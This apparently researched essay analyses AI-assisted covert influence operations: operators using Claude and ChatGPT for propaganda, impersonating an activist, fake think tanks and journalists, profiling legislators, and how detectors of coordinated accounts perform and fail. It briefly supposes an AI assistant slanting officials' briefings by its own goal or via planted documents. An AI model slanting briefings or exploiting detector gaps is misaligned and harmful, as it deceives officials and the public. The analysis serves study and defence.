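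In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce daily content for Radio Lengo Songo. An investigation by the project All Eyes on Wagner found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station in 2017. Claude turned the operator's talking points into scripts and posts. It also wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and helped score the staff's articles.

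Anthropic rated this operation Category Four, the highest rating in its report. But the station was part of the operation from the beginning, so its own broadcasts weren't a breakout in Nimmo's sense. Local news outlets also carried the content, which is better evidence that it spread.

In all of these cases, people chose the audience and the message, and used AI for work that extra staff could have done. The broadcasters would have had much the same listeners without AI. They also didn't need to find well-connected people to spread their message, because they could already reach a large audience directly, through the kind of broadcast that Goel and colleagues found behind most popular content on Twitter.

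### Accounts run by agents

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), published in The New York Times in September, describes campaigns in which AI took on more of the work. US officials and security researchers told the reporters that hundreds of AI agents had opened fake accounts, filled them with false posts and coordinated the messaging. The operators used Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. Investigators traced some of the campaigns to the Chinese and Iranian states and two others to private Israeli companies. The officials and researchers considered the campaigns crude.

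The syndicated version, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), adds that the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans and had nearly 80,000 followers. They were probably part of the network that Meta removed in August, which had four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts with about 79,400 followers, an average of more than 2,500 per Instagram account. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) describes the network's invented activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta.

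These accounts also tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. This is a crude way of seeding hubs, because an account can tag anyone with a public profile, whatever their ties. The reports contain no example of a tagged person passing the message on.

One of the Israeli campaigns came from IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group. A US official said its agents had created thousands of accounts and posted comments about Israel's coming election, both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

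The company's co-founder, Maor Sellek, disputed this, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). He said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts for defensive research and given agents control of them, that only about 1,000 worked, and that their comments were not very successful. Sellek and the official therefore disagree about the campaign's purpose and whether the agents opened the accounts themselves. Sellek has an obvious reason to play the campaign down, and the official spoke anonymously. Posting on both sides would fit either an experiment or an attempt to start arguments.

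OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two Chinese operations that used ChatGPT. The first, which probably involved staff at a private company that worked for provincial governments, used it to write comments and draw comic strips that blamed data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills. The second used it to produce cartoons and short comments criticising US tariffs and technology policy. The users supplied the themes in both operations. OpenAI rated the activity Category One, and most of the posts it identified got little or no observable engagement.

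OpenAI needs data centres and was a target of false claims from connected accounts, so it had some reason to make the operations sound effective. Its finding that they achieved little is therefore more credible.

The first group's results fell short of the ambitions in its work reports, which discussed how to use Facebook's groups, recommendation systems and advertising tools, and how to test topics and audiences repeatedly. The reports are good evidence of what the operators wanted to do, though operators also write such reports to please their superiors.

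### Did anyone use the network?

None of these campaigns provides clear evidence that operators mapped a social network and chose seeds by their position in it, though some used existing relationships in simpler ways.

The Israeli network in Meta's report used a small cluster of accounts to target New York's mayoral race, posting in local Facebook groups. An Iranian network that targeted several African countries posted in activist groups. Groups let an operator reach an existing community without first mapping its social network, which would help if political views spread as complex contagions. Meta doesn't report whether members changed their views or repeated the messages elsewhere.

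The Chinese operators in OpenAI's report tried to steer someone who already had an audience. Posing as Chinese immigrants, students and mothers in the United States, they prepared messages to a YouTuber encouraging a former Chinese police officer to talk about American policy failures. OpenAI thought this tactic was new. The operators used fake audience members to influence what real viewers would hear. This is close to seeding, but to choose a target, the operators only had to notice someone who was already critical and had viewers.

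The campaign that came closest to using personal ties was run by people whom Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition movement in exile. They had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts in his style. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The impersonation accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

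The operators impersonated a trusted person rather than persuading him to pass on their message. They also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. But they sorted their wider list of targets by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history, not by connections. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because it was distributed through the movement's own media and amplifier accounts, so the rating is almost no evidence of whether the private conversations worked.

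An espionage case in the same report is a clearer example of choosing people for their connections. A Chinese operator used Claude to analyse messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and to approach people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur military units. The operator offered some of them money for information. The method resembles network targeting, but the operator's aim was to collect information rather than spread influence.

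Outsiders can also mistake an ordinary pattern of sharing for deliberate placement. *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, by the US think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), examined 19 Bluesky accounts that resembled earlier Iranian operations. It found the accounts embedded in 15 communities that had few ties to one another, and 11 of those communities relied heavily on a single account.

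But the researchers built this map from people's reposts of the 19 accounts. If most people reposted only one of them, each account would appear at the centre of its own cluster, even if the reposters were closely connected in ways the map left out. So the map doesn't prove that anyone deliberately placed the accounts in separate communities. The researchers also don't claim to have proved that Iran ran the accounts.

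Their engagement figures should be read with similar care. Posts meant to deepen divisions over the war with Iran averaged 150 reposts, but about 42% of all posts in the dataset were other people's posts that the 19 accounts had shared, so some of the apparent success may be due to popular users who had nothing to do with Iran. The repost counts for the accounts themselves are better evidence. One account was reposted by 3,048 different accounts, which suggests a real audience unless many of those were also fake.

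SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) objects more generally that maps and platform metrics are useful only if they help estimate what changed compared with what would have happened anyway. None of these case reports includes that comparison.

### What the caught cases leave out

These published cases are a poor sample of AI-assisted campaigns because the companies that report them can only report what they catch. Wanless (2020) noted in *On Disinformation* that much of what people know about influence operations comes from social media companies, and AI developers have since become another major source. AI-assisted campaigns may rarely reach anyone, and their operators may ignore network structure, as these cases suggest, but the cases are weak evidence for either conclusion.

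Nobody can work out the true success rate of campaigns from the published cases without knowing how likely investigators are to catch successful and unsuccessful ones. Suppose ten of 100 campaigns win a large audience. If careful people run those ten, investigators might catch one of them and 54 of the other 90. Fewer than 2% of the published cases would then be successes, although the true figure is 10%. But large audiences also attract attention. If investigators instead caught six of the successful campaigns and nine of the others, 40% of the published cases would be successes.

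Early detection is another problem, because a campaign that a developer stops before launch has no reach but might have had some if left alone. However, Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so the ordinary ones it left out may well have been less impressive.

Developers also can't see campaigns that run on somebody else's model. Operators who download an open model can run it on their own machines, where no AI company can monitor them or shut them down. Even an operator who uses Claude or ChatGPT could choose seeds with ordinary network software and ask the AI only to write the messages, so the developer wouldn't see the targeting. The lack of network targeting in these reports is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, especially for the most capable operators.

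Companies that sell influence campaigns have an incentive to exaggerate what they can do. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri's documents advertised a "military-grade" system, and its dashboard counted views that its own accounts could generate, so a client would have had difficulty telling how many people had seen the content. Companies that get caught have an incentive to play down their work, and IntelEye's description of its project as unsuccessful research may be an example.

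The low reach described in these reports is still somewhat informative about campaigns that rely on volume. To move millions of people this way, a campaign has to post in public, and it would be hard to do that for long without anyone noticing, though they might not learn who was behind it. A campaign built on a few hundred private conversations would leave much less to find. Anthropic could describe the conversations with the Iranian activist's contacts because the operators ran them through Claude. If the operators had used a model on their own computer, the people most likely to notice would have been the contacts, who apparently thought they were talking to a friend.

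## Reaching decision makers through intermediaries

An operator who wants a minister to drop a tariff may only need to convince the adviser who briefs her, or place an article in a newspaper the adviser reads, rather than change public opinion. An intermediary is a person or institution through which a message reaches someone else. The main intermediaries for ministers and legislators are staff, outside experts, journalists and the constituents who contact them.

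The circle of staff around a legislator is small and fairly easy to map. A member of the US House of Representatives can have at most 18 permanent full-time staff, and commercial directories list the people in the senior jobs. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) used such a directory to invite the top policy staff of every office in Congress to take a survey. The response rate implies that they invited only about 1,050 people.

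When the target is one person, such as a minister, adding random seeds no longer helps much because hardly any of them will know that person. Getting the message passed on becomes easier, though, because relaying information is part of an adviser's job. A legislative director, for example, has to recommend something before the vote.

The last step, persuading the minister, is probably harder. She hears from several advisers, has views of her own and answers to her party. A one-point shift in average opinion can decide a close election, but a minister who is one point less keen on a tariff will still sign it.

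### How officials learn what the public wants

In August 2016, 101 chiefs of staff and legislative directors from 91 offices answered the survey. About 80% said that constituents' opinions were extremely or very important in the advice they gave. The researchers later interviewed 18 of them and learned that offices generally log every call, email, letter and fax in a database, sorted by issue and position. Staff often use the totals when they recommend how to vote on a bill, and they also use them at weekly meetings to decide which issues deserve the office's attention.

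Even so, staff often misjudged what their constituents wanted. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked them to estimate what share of people in their district or state supported each of five policies, then compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys. Support for background checks on gun sales was at least 73% everywhere, but 91% of staff guessed too low. On limits to carbon emissions, 72% of those who answered were off by more than 7 percentage points, which is roughly the uncertainty in the survey estimates. Every Democratic staff member underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, and nearly every Republican overestimated it.

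Staff whose bosses faced close elections were generally no more accurate. Errors were larger among staff whose own opinions differed from their constituents' and among those who had more contact with business and conservative groups. These are correlations, but the survey also contained two experiments. In one, staff were more likely to treat letters as representative of their constituents when the letters came from businesses than when they came from ordinary people.

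The other was a list experiment, which is a way to ask about something embarrassing. People say how many items on a list apply to them without saying which, and only some people's lists include the sensitive item. The difference in average count between the two groups implied that about 45% of staff had changed their opinion about legislation after a group gave their boss a campaign contribution, though that figure is rough because there were only about 100 respondents.

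These results are somewhat encouraging for an operator, because they suggest that what staff believe about public opinion depends on who seems to be speaking. But some of the error seems to come from the staff's own politics, which would hinder an outsider as often as it helped. The survey also measured what staff believed, not how anyone voted. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues cite a study by Montgomery and Nyhan, who found that members of Congress who exchanged more senior staff behaved more alike than their other characteristics would predict. So staff probably do influence their bosses, though members may also hire from offices they already agree with.

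A staff directory doesn't show whom the staff listen to. Nearly half of the Democratic staff said that information from unions was very or extremely important to their advice, compared with 7% of the Republicans. Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* that congressional offices also ask stakeholders for their views, as well as recording those they receive. An operator who became one of the people an office calls would have far better access than one who writes in.

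Better data may do little to prevent false impressions of the public if staff don't look at it. PoliSciData's *Beyond the Dashboard* summarises two field experiments in which very few legislative staff accepted an invitation to look at accurate figures on their constituents' opinions.

### Letters from constituents who don't exist

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators would answer letters written by AI. According to their Brookings article, students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, and the researchers used these to train GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, to write more. They sent about 35,000 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to 7,200 state legislators, randomly choosing which legislators got which emails.

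Legislators answered the AI's letters only about 2 percentage points less often than the students', and on three of the six issues there was no difference. According to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*, the students' letters did better on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, while the AI's may have done slightly better on education. One person who replied asked how "Rebecca" could be a single father and also asked to meet face to face.

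The experiment used a model that is now very old, so the gap today would probably be smaller, unless offices have become more suspicious. A reply shows that somebody thought the letter worth answering, but not that it changed a legislator's mind. Susan Lerner of the campaign group Common Cause New York told Gothamist that email is a limited test, since legislators spend more time reaching people in other ways, such as social media.

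A false letter that persuades nobody could still have an effect by adding to an office's tally of messages. Suppose an office receives 60 messages about a bill, 40 against it and 20 in favour. Letters in favour from 30 invented constituents would make the tally 50 to 40 for the bill. This could matter for a bill that few people write about, but much less for one that brings in thousands of messages. Some of the congressional staff whom Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues interviewed said they could tell whether a message came from a resident. That would be a serious obstacle if they are right, but they were judging their own ability.

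The experiment on business letters suggests that influence doesn't depend only on the number of letters. If staff assume an organisation speaks for many people, one letter from an apparently respectable organisation may influence them more than 30 from apparent citizens.

### False institutes and borrowed witnesses

The International Burke Institute calls itself an expert community based in Israel. Its website lists famous scholars and ranks countries on a "sovereignty index" that flatters Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), people in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts and comments promoting the site. ChatGPT did not write the site's articles. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some credited to the wrong person, such as a paper on migration attributed to an Australian professor of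 food science.

Some of the listed experts did not know they were on the site. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the list included at least three of its current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. Fortune (2026) contacted a listed author who learned about it from the reporter, and noted that others on the list had died before the institute existed.

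The institute published a statement maintaining that it is a legitimate think tank. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the statement had no named author and didn't address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner of the institute. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not tell how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

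The posts got few views, and OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale. Public reach is a poor measure of a fake institute's potential influence, though, because its most useful reader might be one researcher in a parliamentary office who copies the index into a briefing. There is no evidence that this happened. Phoning one of the experts would have exposed the institute as fake, so it was a risk mainly to readers who didn't take the time to check.

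Operators can also use the name of a real institute. Anthropic found that a user linked to an Iranian state propaganda body attributed false claims to the think tanks CSIS, Brookings and RAND during the 2026 war. This takes much less work than building an institute, but the real institute can deny the claim.

Some fronts employ real people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America that the company calls Dark Clark. The operators seem to have controlled the Social Research Center through an invented person, "Mia Clark". The centre said it studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Local employees produced much of its research in good faith and apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Such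 employees can attend meetings, and they can answer questions more convincingly than a fake profile because they believe what they say about their employer.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) summarises the operators' account of sending a single fake email to schools in Lima, Peru, in May 2026. Posing as the regional education authority, they told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned the nationalist Stepan Bandera, a source of tension between Ukrainians and Poles. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. It rated the operation Category Five, the highest rating it has given any operation it has disrupted.

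The operators didn't have to persuade any of these people that Ukraine was in the wrong. Journalists reported a strange instruction, and a politician commented on the news. The message did reach an elected official through intermediaries, but the comment doesn't show that it changed a vote. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warns against believing their reports. AI seems to have played a small part. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write those reports for an unknown superior, though Antoniuk adds that they also used it to create fake leaked documents.

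An operation that Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) aimed more directly at institutions. One person used Claude to run five lines of work against the Muslim Brotherhood and critics of the UAE's conduct in Sudan. These included about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that published human-rights reports under an identity copied from a real Swiss organisation.

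The same person ghost-wrote testimony for two named people to give at a session of the UN Human Rights Council, using the identity of a real Sudanese human-rights organisation. Neither speech was to mention the UAE. The Council would have heard a government's message from apparently independent local witnesses.

Anthropic's accounts differ on whether the testimony was delivered. Its summary of trends refers to "ghost-written testimony delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". In the case report, Anthropic describes delivery only as the goal and writes that it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience. Both could be true if somebody gave the speeches but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the right people heard them. It is safer to conclude that the operator wrote the testimony, and to treat its delivery and effect as unproven.

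### Journalists who don't exist

Journalists are useful intermediaries because officials and their staff read the news, and because an editor's decision to publish makes an article look more trustworthy. Bogus Bylines, the second operation in OpenAI's October report, used seven invented writers to place almost 100 articles in more than a dozen online outlets. Mina (2026) explains in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that the operators in Iran used ChatGPT to fit their drafts to each outlet's guidelines and write emails to editors. Most of the invented writers were supposedly American freelancers. Several had social media profiles, so an editor who looked one up might find earlier articles and a plausible biography.

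One column, by "Ervin B. Hoskins", appeared in the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in Florida. The paper's publisher received it from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied him with articles for years. He found the column thoughtful and, because he trusted PeaceVoice, didn't check who Hoskins was. PeaceVoice hadn't known about the deception either.

This is close to network targeting, because a service that supplies articles to many newspapers resembles a node with high betweenness, and one editor's approval there can lead to publication in several of them. But Mina's account doesn't show that the operators chose PeaceVoice for that reason. They may have written to everyone who accepts opinion pieces.

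The outlets were mostly small. Some of the articles were in Daily Kos's community section, where users can post without an editor's approval. Mina also points out that the arguments weren't necessarily false, but that even a reader who is right to criticise a war deserves to know when a government's supporters wrote the article. OpenAI thought a commercial company might have run the campaign for a client, but could not identify it. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the operators' social media comments, which drew little response, Category Two.

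NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, in general, campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. OpenAI draws a similar conclusion from the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years. This is plausible, but Breakout Scale ratings can't establish it, because the scale automatically puts any operation that mainstream media carry at Category Four or above. Audience figures for the articles would be better evidence, though they wouldn't show whether anyone in government read the articles.

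A false journalist can also approach experts. In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, received a request for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee from "Michael Chen", a reporter for a news site called *The Wire by Acutus*. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* found no sign that a reporter by that name was connected to the site. An AI detector classed 69% of the site's 94 articles as entirely AI-generated and 28% as partly AI-generated. The site's public code included a button for generating a draft and a field for suggesting questions to an "AI interviewer".

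Acutus, however, describes itself as a source of independent reporting that draws on experts from many industries. AI detectors make mistakes, but the code makes it hard to believe that human reporters wrote most of the articles. Who is behind the site is less certain. Model Republic reports links to Targeted Victory, a political firm, and says that OpenAI's super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) appears to be funding the site. The tools for generating articles don't show who pays for the site, and Acutus names no owner or editor.

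If the allegation is right, a domestic company's allies used a fake newsroom in a debate about laws that affect the company. The site offers its articles free to other publishers, so the articles could reach readers beyond the site. It is not known whether any legislator or staff member has relied on one of them.

### Profiles and stolen identities

The UAE-linked operator also used Claude to compile detailed files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. The parliament has 720 members, so the operator was deliberately selecting individuals rather than targeting a broad audience. Other files covered critics of the UAE among the UN Special Rapporteurs, the independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council. An operator can use such files to discredit an intermediary whom officials already trust, which may be easier than getting them to trust a new one.

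Anthropic also could not confirm that these files reached their intended readers. The operator's instructions named senior UAE officials as the recipients, so some of the files may have served mainly to impress them. A file on a legislator could be a first step toward identifying whom she listens to, but it does not identify those people itself.

The leaked documents from GoLaxy, the Chinese company mentioned in the first section, raise the same difficulty. Vanderbilt University researchers who studied them reported that the company had gathered data on at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. GoLaxy denied collecting data to target US officials. A collection of that size covers much of the elite network an operator would need, but its existence doesn't show that anybody used it to approach those people.

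Impersonation exploits the trust a target already has in the supposed sender. The clearest example is the MEK-linked operation that used Claude to imitate an Iranian activist, though none of the contacts it deceived have been reported to be officials. A minister's aide would have more ways to verify a sender, such as asking a colleague in person, but she also receives many messages from people she has met only once.

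Investigators know least about private approaches like these. In an earlier case involving an account called Focus Lens News, OpenAI could rate the public posts, which few real people seem to have shared, but it had too little evidence to assess the operation's attempts to trick particular people (social engineering).

### How the odds combine

Invented numbers can illustrate how hard it can be to influence an official through private approaches to the official's contacts. Suppose a contact engages with the operator with probability 0.3, a contact who engages passes the message on with probability 0.2, and a message that arrives influences the official with probability 0.1. A single route then works with probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006, or about one time in 170.

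With twenty independent routes, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.994<sup>20</sup>, or about 11%. If each contact has a 5% chance of reporting the approach, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. The operator is therefore almost six times as likely to be reported as to succeed.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of moving the official | Chance of at least one report |
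|---|---|---|
| Twenty routes, as above | 11% | 64% |
| Every contact engages | 33% | 64% |
| Only one official in ten can change position, but any message that arrives is enough for that one | 7% | 64% |
| One message does nothing, but two or more work half the time | 17% | 64% |
| Each contact reports with a probability of 1% | 11% | 18% |
| One hundred routes | 45% | 99% |

The second row shows the limit of better AI persuasion. An AI system that got every contact to engage would triple the chance of success but still fail two times out of three, because the contact's decision to speak up and the official's response depend on people it isn't talking to. It could do better if a more convincing argument also made contacts more willing to pass it on.

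Whether the routes are independent matters more as the operator adds routes. In the first row, each message that arrives has a separate chance of changing the official's position. In the third, the official may have promised voters the tariff or have no power to drop it, and adding routes doesn't change that. With 100 routes, the chance of success would be 45% if the routes were independent, but at most 10% if only one official in ten were open to change.

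The routes could also strengthen one another. On average, 1.2 of the twenty contacts pass the message on, and two or more do so about a third of the time. An official who ignores one adviser may listen when two seem to have reached the same view independently. This is complex contagion on a very small scale, and the main reason several false or misled sources could achieve more than the first row suggests. The effect works only while the official doesn't know the sources have a common origin.

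The reporting rate has a very large effect on the estimate, but there is almost no data on it. The 5% figure could be far too high, since someone who receives an odd email may delete it without telling anyone, or far too low for staff with security training. If one report always stopped the operator before any message took effect, the chance of success in the first row would fall from 11% to about 4%. But a report doesn't necessarily end the effort. The Burke Institute's website was still publishing new material more than a week after OpenAI exposed it.

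The odds of success also depend on the operator's goal. Someone who needs any one of ten similar legislators, each with twenty separate routes, would succeed about 70% of the time on the original assumptions, though someone would almost certainly report the attempt. This example fits a close committee vote better than a minister's decision. The 0.1 in the chain must also vary with the request. Persuading an official to add a question to a hearing is far easier than persuading her to reverse a public commitment, though none of the cases above measured either.

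### AI assistants in officials' offices

An official's staff may also ask an AI assistant to summarise a bill, sort letters or draft a briefing, which makes the assistant an intermediary. If its answers are slanted, the operator does not have to approach anyone, because the staff member starts the conversation. The first probability in the chain then rises from 0.3 to nearly 1, and the staff member has no suspicious approach to report.

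The slant could come from the company that runs the assistant, from an AI system pursuing a goal of its own, or from documents that an outsider has planted for the assistant to find. In the Burke Institute case, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Meta found that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic websites. An assistant that searches such sites might cite one of the papers without checking whether its author exists. There seems to be no public case of this happening in an official's office.

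Officials already read briefings written by AI. Anthropic describes a local state security bureau in China that used Claude to produce daily briefings on dissidents abroad and turned the method into a manual for its staff. The UAE-linked operator had Claude write intelligence briefs for senior officials. The users in these cases chose the slant, and one Chinese operator told Claude to write from "China's standpoint". The cases are evidence that an assistant can act as an intermediary to officials, but not that anyone has used that position to mislead them.

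Dark Clark may be the closest example to AI reaching a decision maker through intermediaries. Its operators used ChatGPT to write reports to their superior that claimed credit for other people's work. If the superior believed the reports, AI-written text misled someone in authority, though the operators chose to exaggerate.

A small slant could also matter when an assistant sorts constituents' letters. Suppose an office gets 500 letters, 260 for a bill and 240 against. An assistant that misread one in twenty of the supportive letters as opposed would report 247 for and 253 against, reversing the majority. A staff member who checked ten letters at random would most likely find no mistake. But a member of Congress has little reason to base a vote on such a narrow margin, and the same error rate would make no practical difference if the letters were 400 to 100.

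Research on assistants in legislative offices has so far looked more at outgoing letters than at the assistants' influence on the office. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes experiments in which Kreps and Maurice Jakesch compared constituents' trust in standard replies, replies written by people and replies written with varying amounts of AI. It concludes that AI can increase trust by making replies more personal. This gives offices a reason to use AI for correspondence, but the experiments didn't test whether an assistant can change what the people in an office think.

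The closest evidence on that comes from ordinary voters. Velez and colleagues tested a covertly slanted chatbot and found that it had little effect, partly because the subject it was slanted on seldom came up. That limit would matter much less for a staff member working on a bill, who would ask about the bill directly and often. But she would also know more about the subject than most voters and hear from lobbyists on both sides, who have a strong incentive to point out errors in her briefing.

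No published experiment seems to have tested which of these differences matters more. Researchers could ask former legislative staff to write briefings on unfamiliar bills with either a neutral AI assistant or a slightly slanted one. Former legislators would then read the briefings and say how they would vote. If the staff removed the slant while checking their sources, it would not reach the legislators, even if it had been persuasive in the chat.

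## What monitoring can detect

An operator who runs fifty accounts makes decisions for all of them, so the accounts tend to behave alike. Most methods for finding covert campaigns rely on detecting this similar behavior in public posts. They are much less useful against a private approach to an adviser or an editor, which may involve one account and a handful of messages.

### Shared timing, links and text

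The simplest signs of coordination are several accounts posting the same link, copying the same text or reposting the same message at nearly the same time. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) quotes the reasoning behind one such method, which is that many people may share a link but are unlikely to do so repeatedly within a short time of each other unless they are coordinating. It also describes a search for groups spreading propaganda against the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation. That search connected Twitter accounts that had reposted the same tweet within ten seconds of its appearance.

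Similar signs of coordination appear on video platforms. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) reports accounts that promoted the same website and posted within five minutes of one another. Other signs included unusual usernames, identical content and synthetic voices.

Some behaviour looks suspicious only when several accounts do it. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) points out that one account changing its username is normal, but several accounts passing the same names around probably isn't a coincidence. Twenty-three Twitter accounts took the same username within five days in March 2017. Another six accounts shared seven names, some of which seemed to belong to pro-Trump groups and others to anti-Trump groups. These six accounts appeared to be running fake fundraising campaigns for both sides.

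Pacheco and colleagues' method finds accounts that act together for any reason. A fan club promoting a new album could look much like a propaganda campaign, so they recommend inspecting the suspicious groups by hand. Coordination also doesn't have to involve automation. Their case studies included people and likely bots working together.

### Building a similarity network and testing it against chance

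A similarity network, which the survey *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) calls a latent coordination network, joins accounts that behave alike, whether or not they follow each other. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, build one in five steps:

1. They list how often each account used each hashtag, shared each link and reposted each post.
2. They give rare items more weight than popular ones.
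3. They calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. They estimate how often two equally active accounts would be that similar by chance.
5. They combine the results for all of an account's partners into one score and rank the accounts.

An item that *n* out of *N* accounts used gets a weight of ln(1 + *N*/*n*). Among 1,000 accounts, a hashtag that 500 of them used has a weight of 1.1, and a link that only two of them shared has a weight of 6.2. Suppose two accounts each use one such hashtag three times and post one such link once. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity is 0.22 if only the hashtag matches and 0.78 if only the link matches.

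Very active accounts can be highly similar for innocent reasons, since they end up using most of the popular items. To measure this effect, Silva and colleagues simulate accounts that are as active as the real ones but pick items at random in proportion to their popularity. The typical similarity between two simulated accounts is about 0.2 when each uses hashtags ten times and above 0.9 when each uses them 500 times.

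The p-value of a real pair of accounts is the share of simulated pairs that are at least as similar. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs each had a similarity of about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, so the more active pair's similarity was not unusual. A detector that flagged every pair with a similarity above 0.7 would have flagged both.

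Chance is harder to define for timing. If thousands of people repost a news story within minutes, two accounts that do the same may just be following the news. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) compared four definitions of chance. The loosest ignored daily routines and the rush to a popular post, so both could look like coordination. Definitions that accounted for more of these patterns were better at clearing ordinary accounts, but they also attributed some real coordination to chance.

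### Following, contact and shared infrastructure

A "follower map" can reveal fake followers by plotting the order in which an account's followers arrived against the dates when they joined the platform. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, describes sellers who create accounts in bulk and have them follow the same targets one after another. A purchased batch forms a dense cluster on the map, while genuine followers are scattered because they usually joined at many different times. Researchers have found such clusters among the followers of journalists on Twitter.

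One sign of network targeting would be several unrelated accounts that all begin to follow or message the people around one official. Platforms have the data to look for this pattern, but there seems to be no published test of how well such detection would work. Lobbyists, reporters and job seekers also contact many people around the same official, so a detector would need a good estimate of how often this happens innocently.

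Shared infrastructure can be stronger evidence, because independent newspapers don't normally run their websites from one account. Anthropic connected about 70 fake news sites to LKM, the French advertising agency, partly because all of them ran behind a single deployment. LKM had registered the domains within ten weeks, and on September 11, 2025 the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anthropic also saw the same commercial VPN server in two Chinese surveillance cases, but that is weaker evidence because a VPN server can have many unrelated customers.

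### Accuracy on known operations

Researchers usually test detectors on accounts that a platform has already linked to an operation, mixed with ordinary accounts that discussed the same topics. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen coordinated account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

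*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè et al., 2023) tested five signals on 49 million tweets connected to operations from six countries. With earlier researchers' settings, the average AUC for each signal was between 0.47 and 0.61, so some were no better than guessing. Combining the networks built from the five signals and looking for central accounts raised the AUC to 0.84. A model trained on labelled examples reached 0.95. All of these accounts date from 2020 or earlier, before operators had capable language models.

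Silva and colleagues' best method had an average AUC of about 0.75 across nine operations, but its results varied widely. It was almost perfect for the Cuban operation and one Venezuelan operation. For one Iranian operation, its AUC was 0.34, which means it usually rated the coordinated accounts as less suspicious than the ordinary ones. An investigator facing a new campaign wouldn't know in advance which of these cases it resembled.

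The scores also leave out accounts that did too little to judge. Silva and colleagues required at least ten relevant posts and ten reasonably common items, and only about half of the roughly 10,000 accounts in the operations met both requirements. Excluding the operation from the United Arab Emirates, about a third did. Accounts that an operator uses only for a few private messages would also be left out.

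The benchmarks are also limited to operations that platforms caught. Iannucci and colleagues found that the loosest definitions of chance identified the labelled accounts best, which suggests that these accounts made little effort to blend in. Accounts that hid better may be missing from the datasets.

### Campaigns written by language models

Language models make detectors that depend on repetition less effective, because every account can have its own wording. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports that existing detectors are less accurate on accounts run by language models, because many rely on language patterns or analyze content in isolation.

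*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. It added invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels each to real data from up to 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging platform where channels broadcast to subscribers. A language model wrote the campaigns' messages, along with ordinary posts as cover. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels were part of one.

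Detectors for copied text, shared links and matching times worked very well on campaigns with those traits, but only about as well as guessing on campaigns without them. A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better, with an AUC of 1.00 for every campaign that pushed its message four times a day per channel, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

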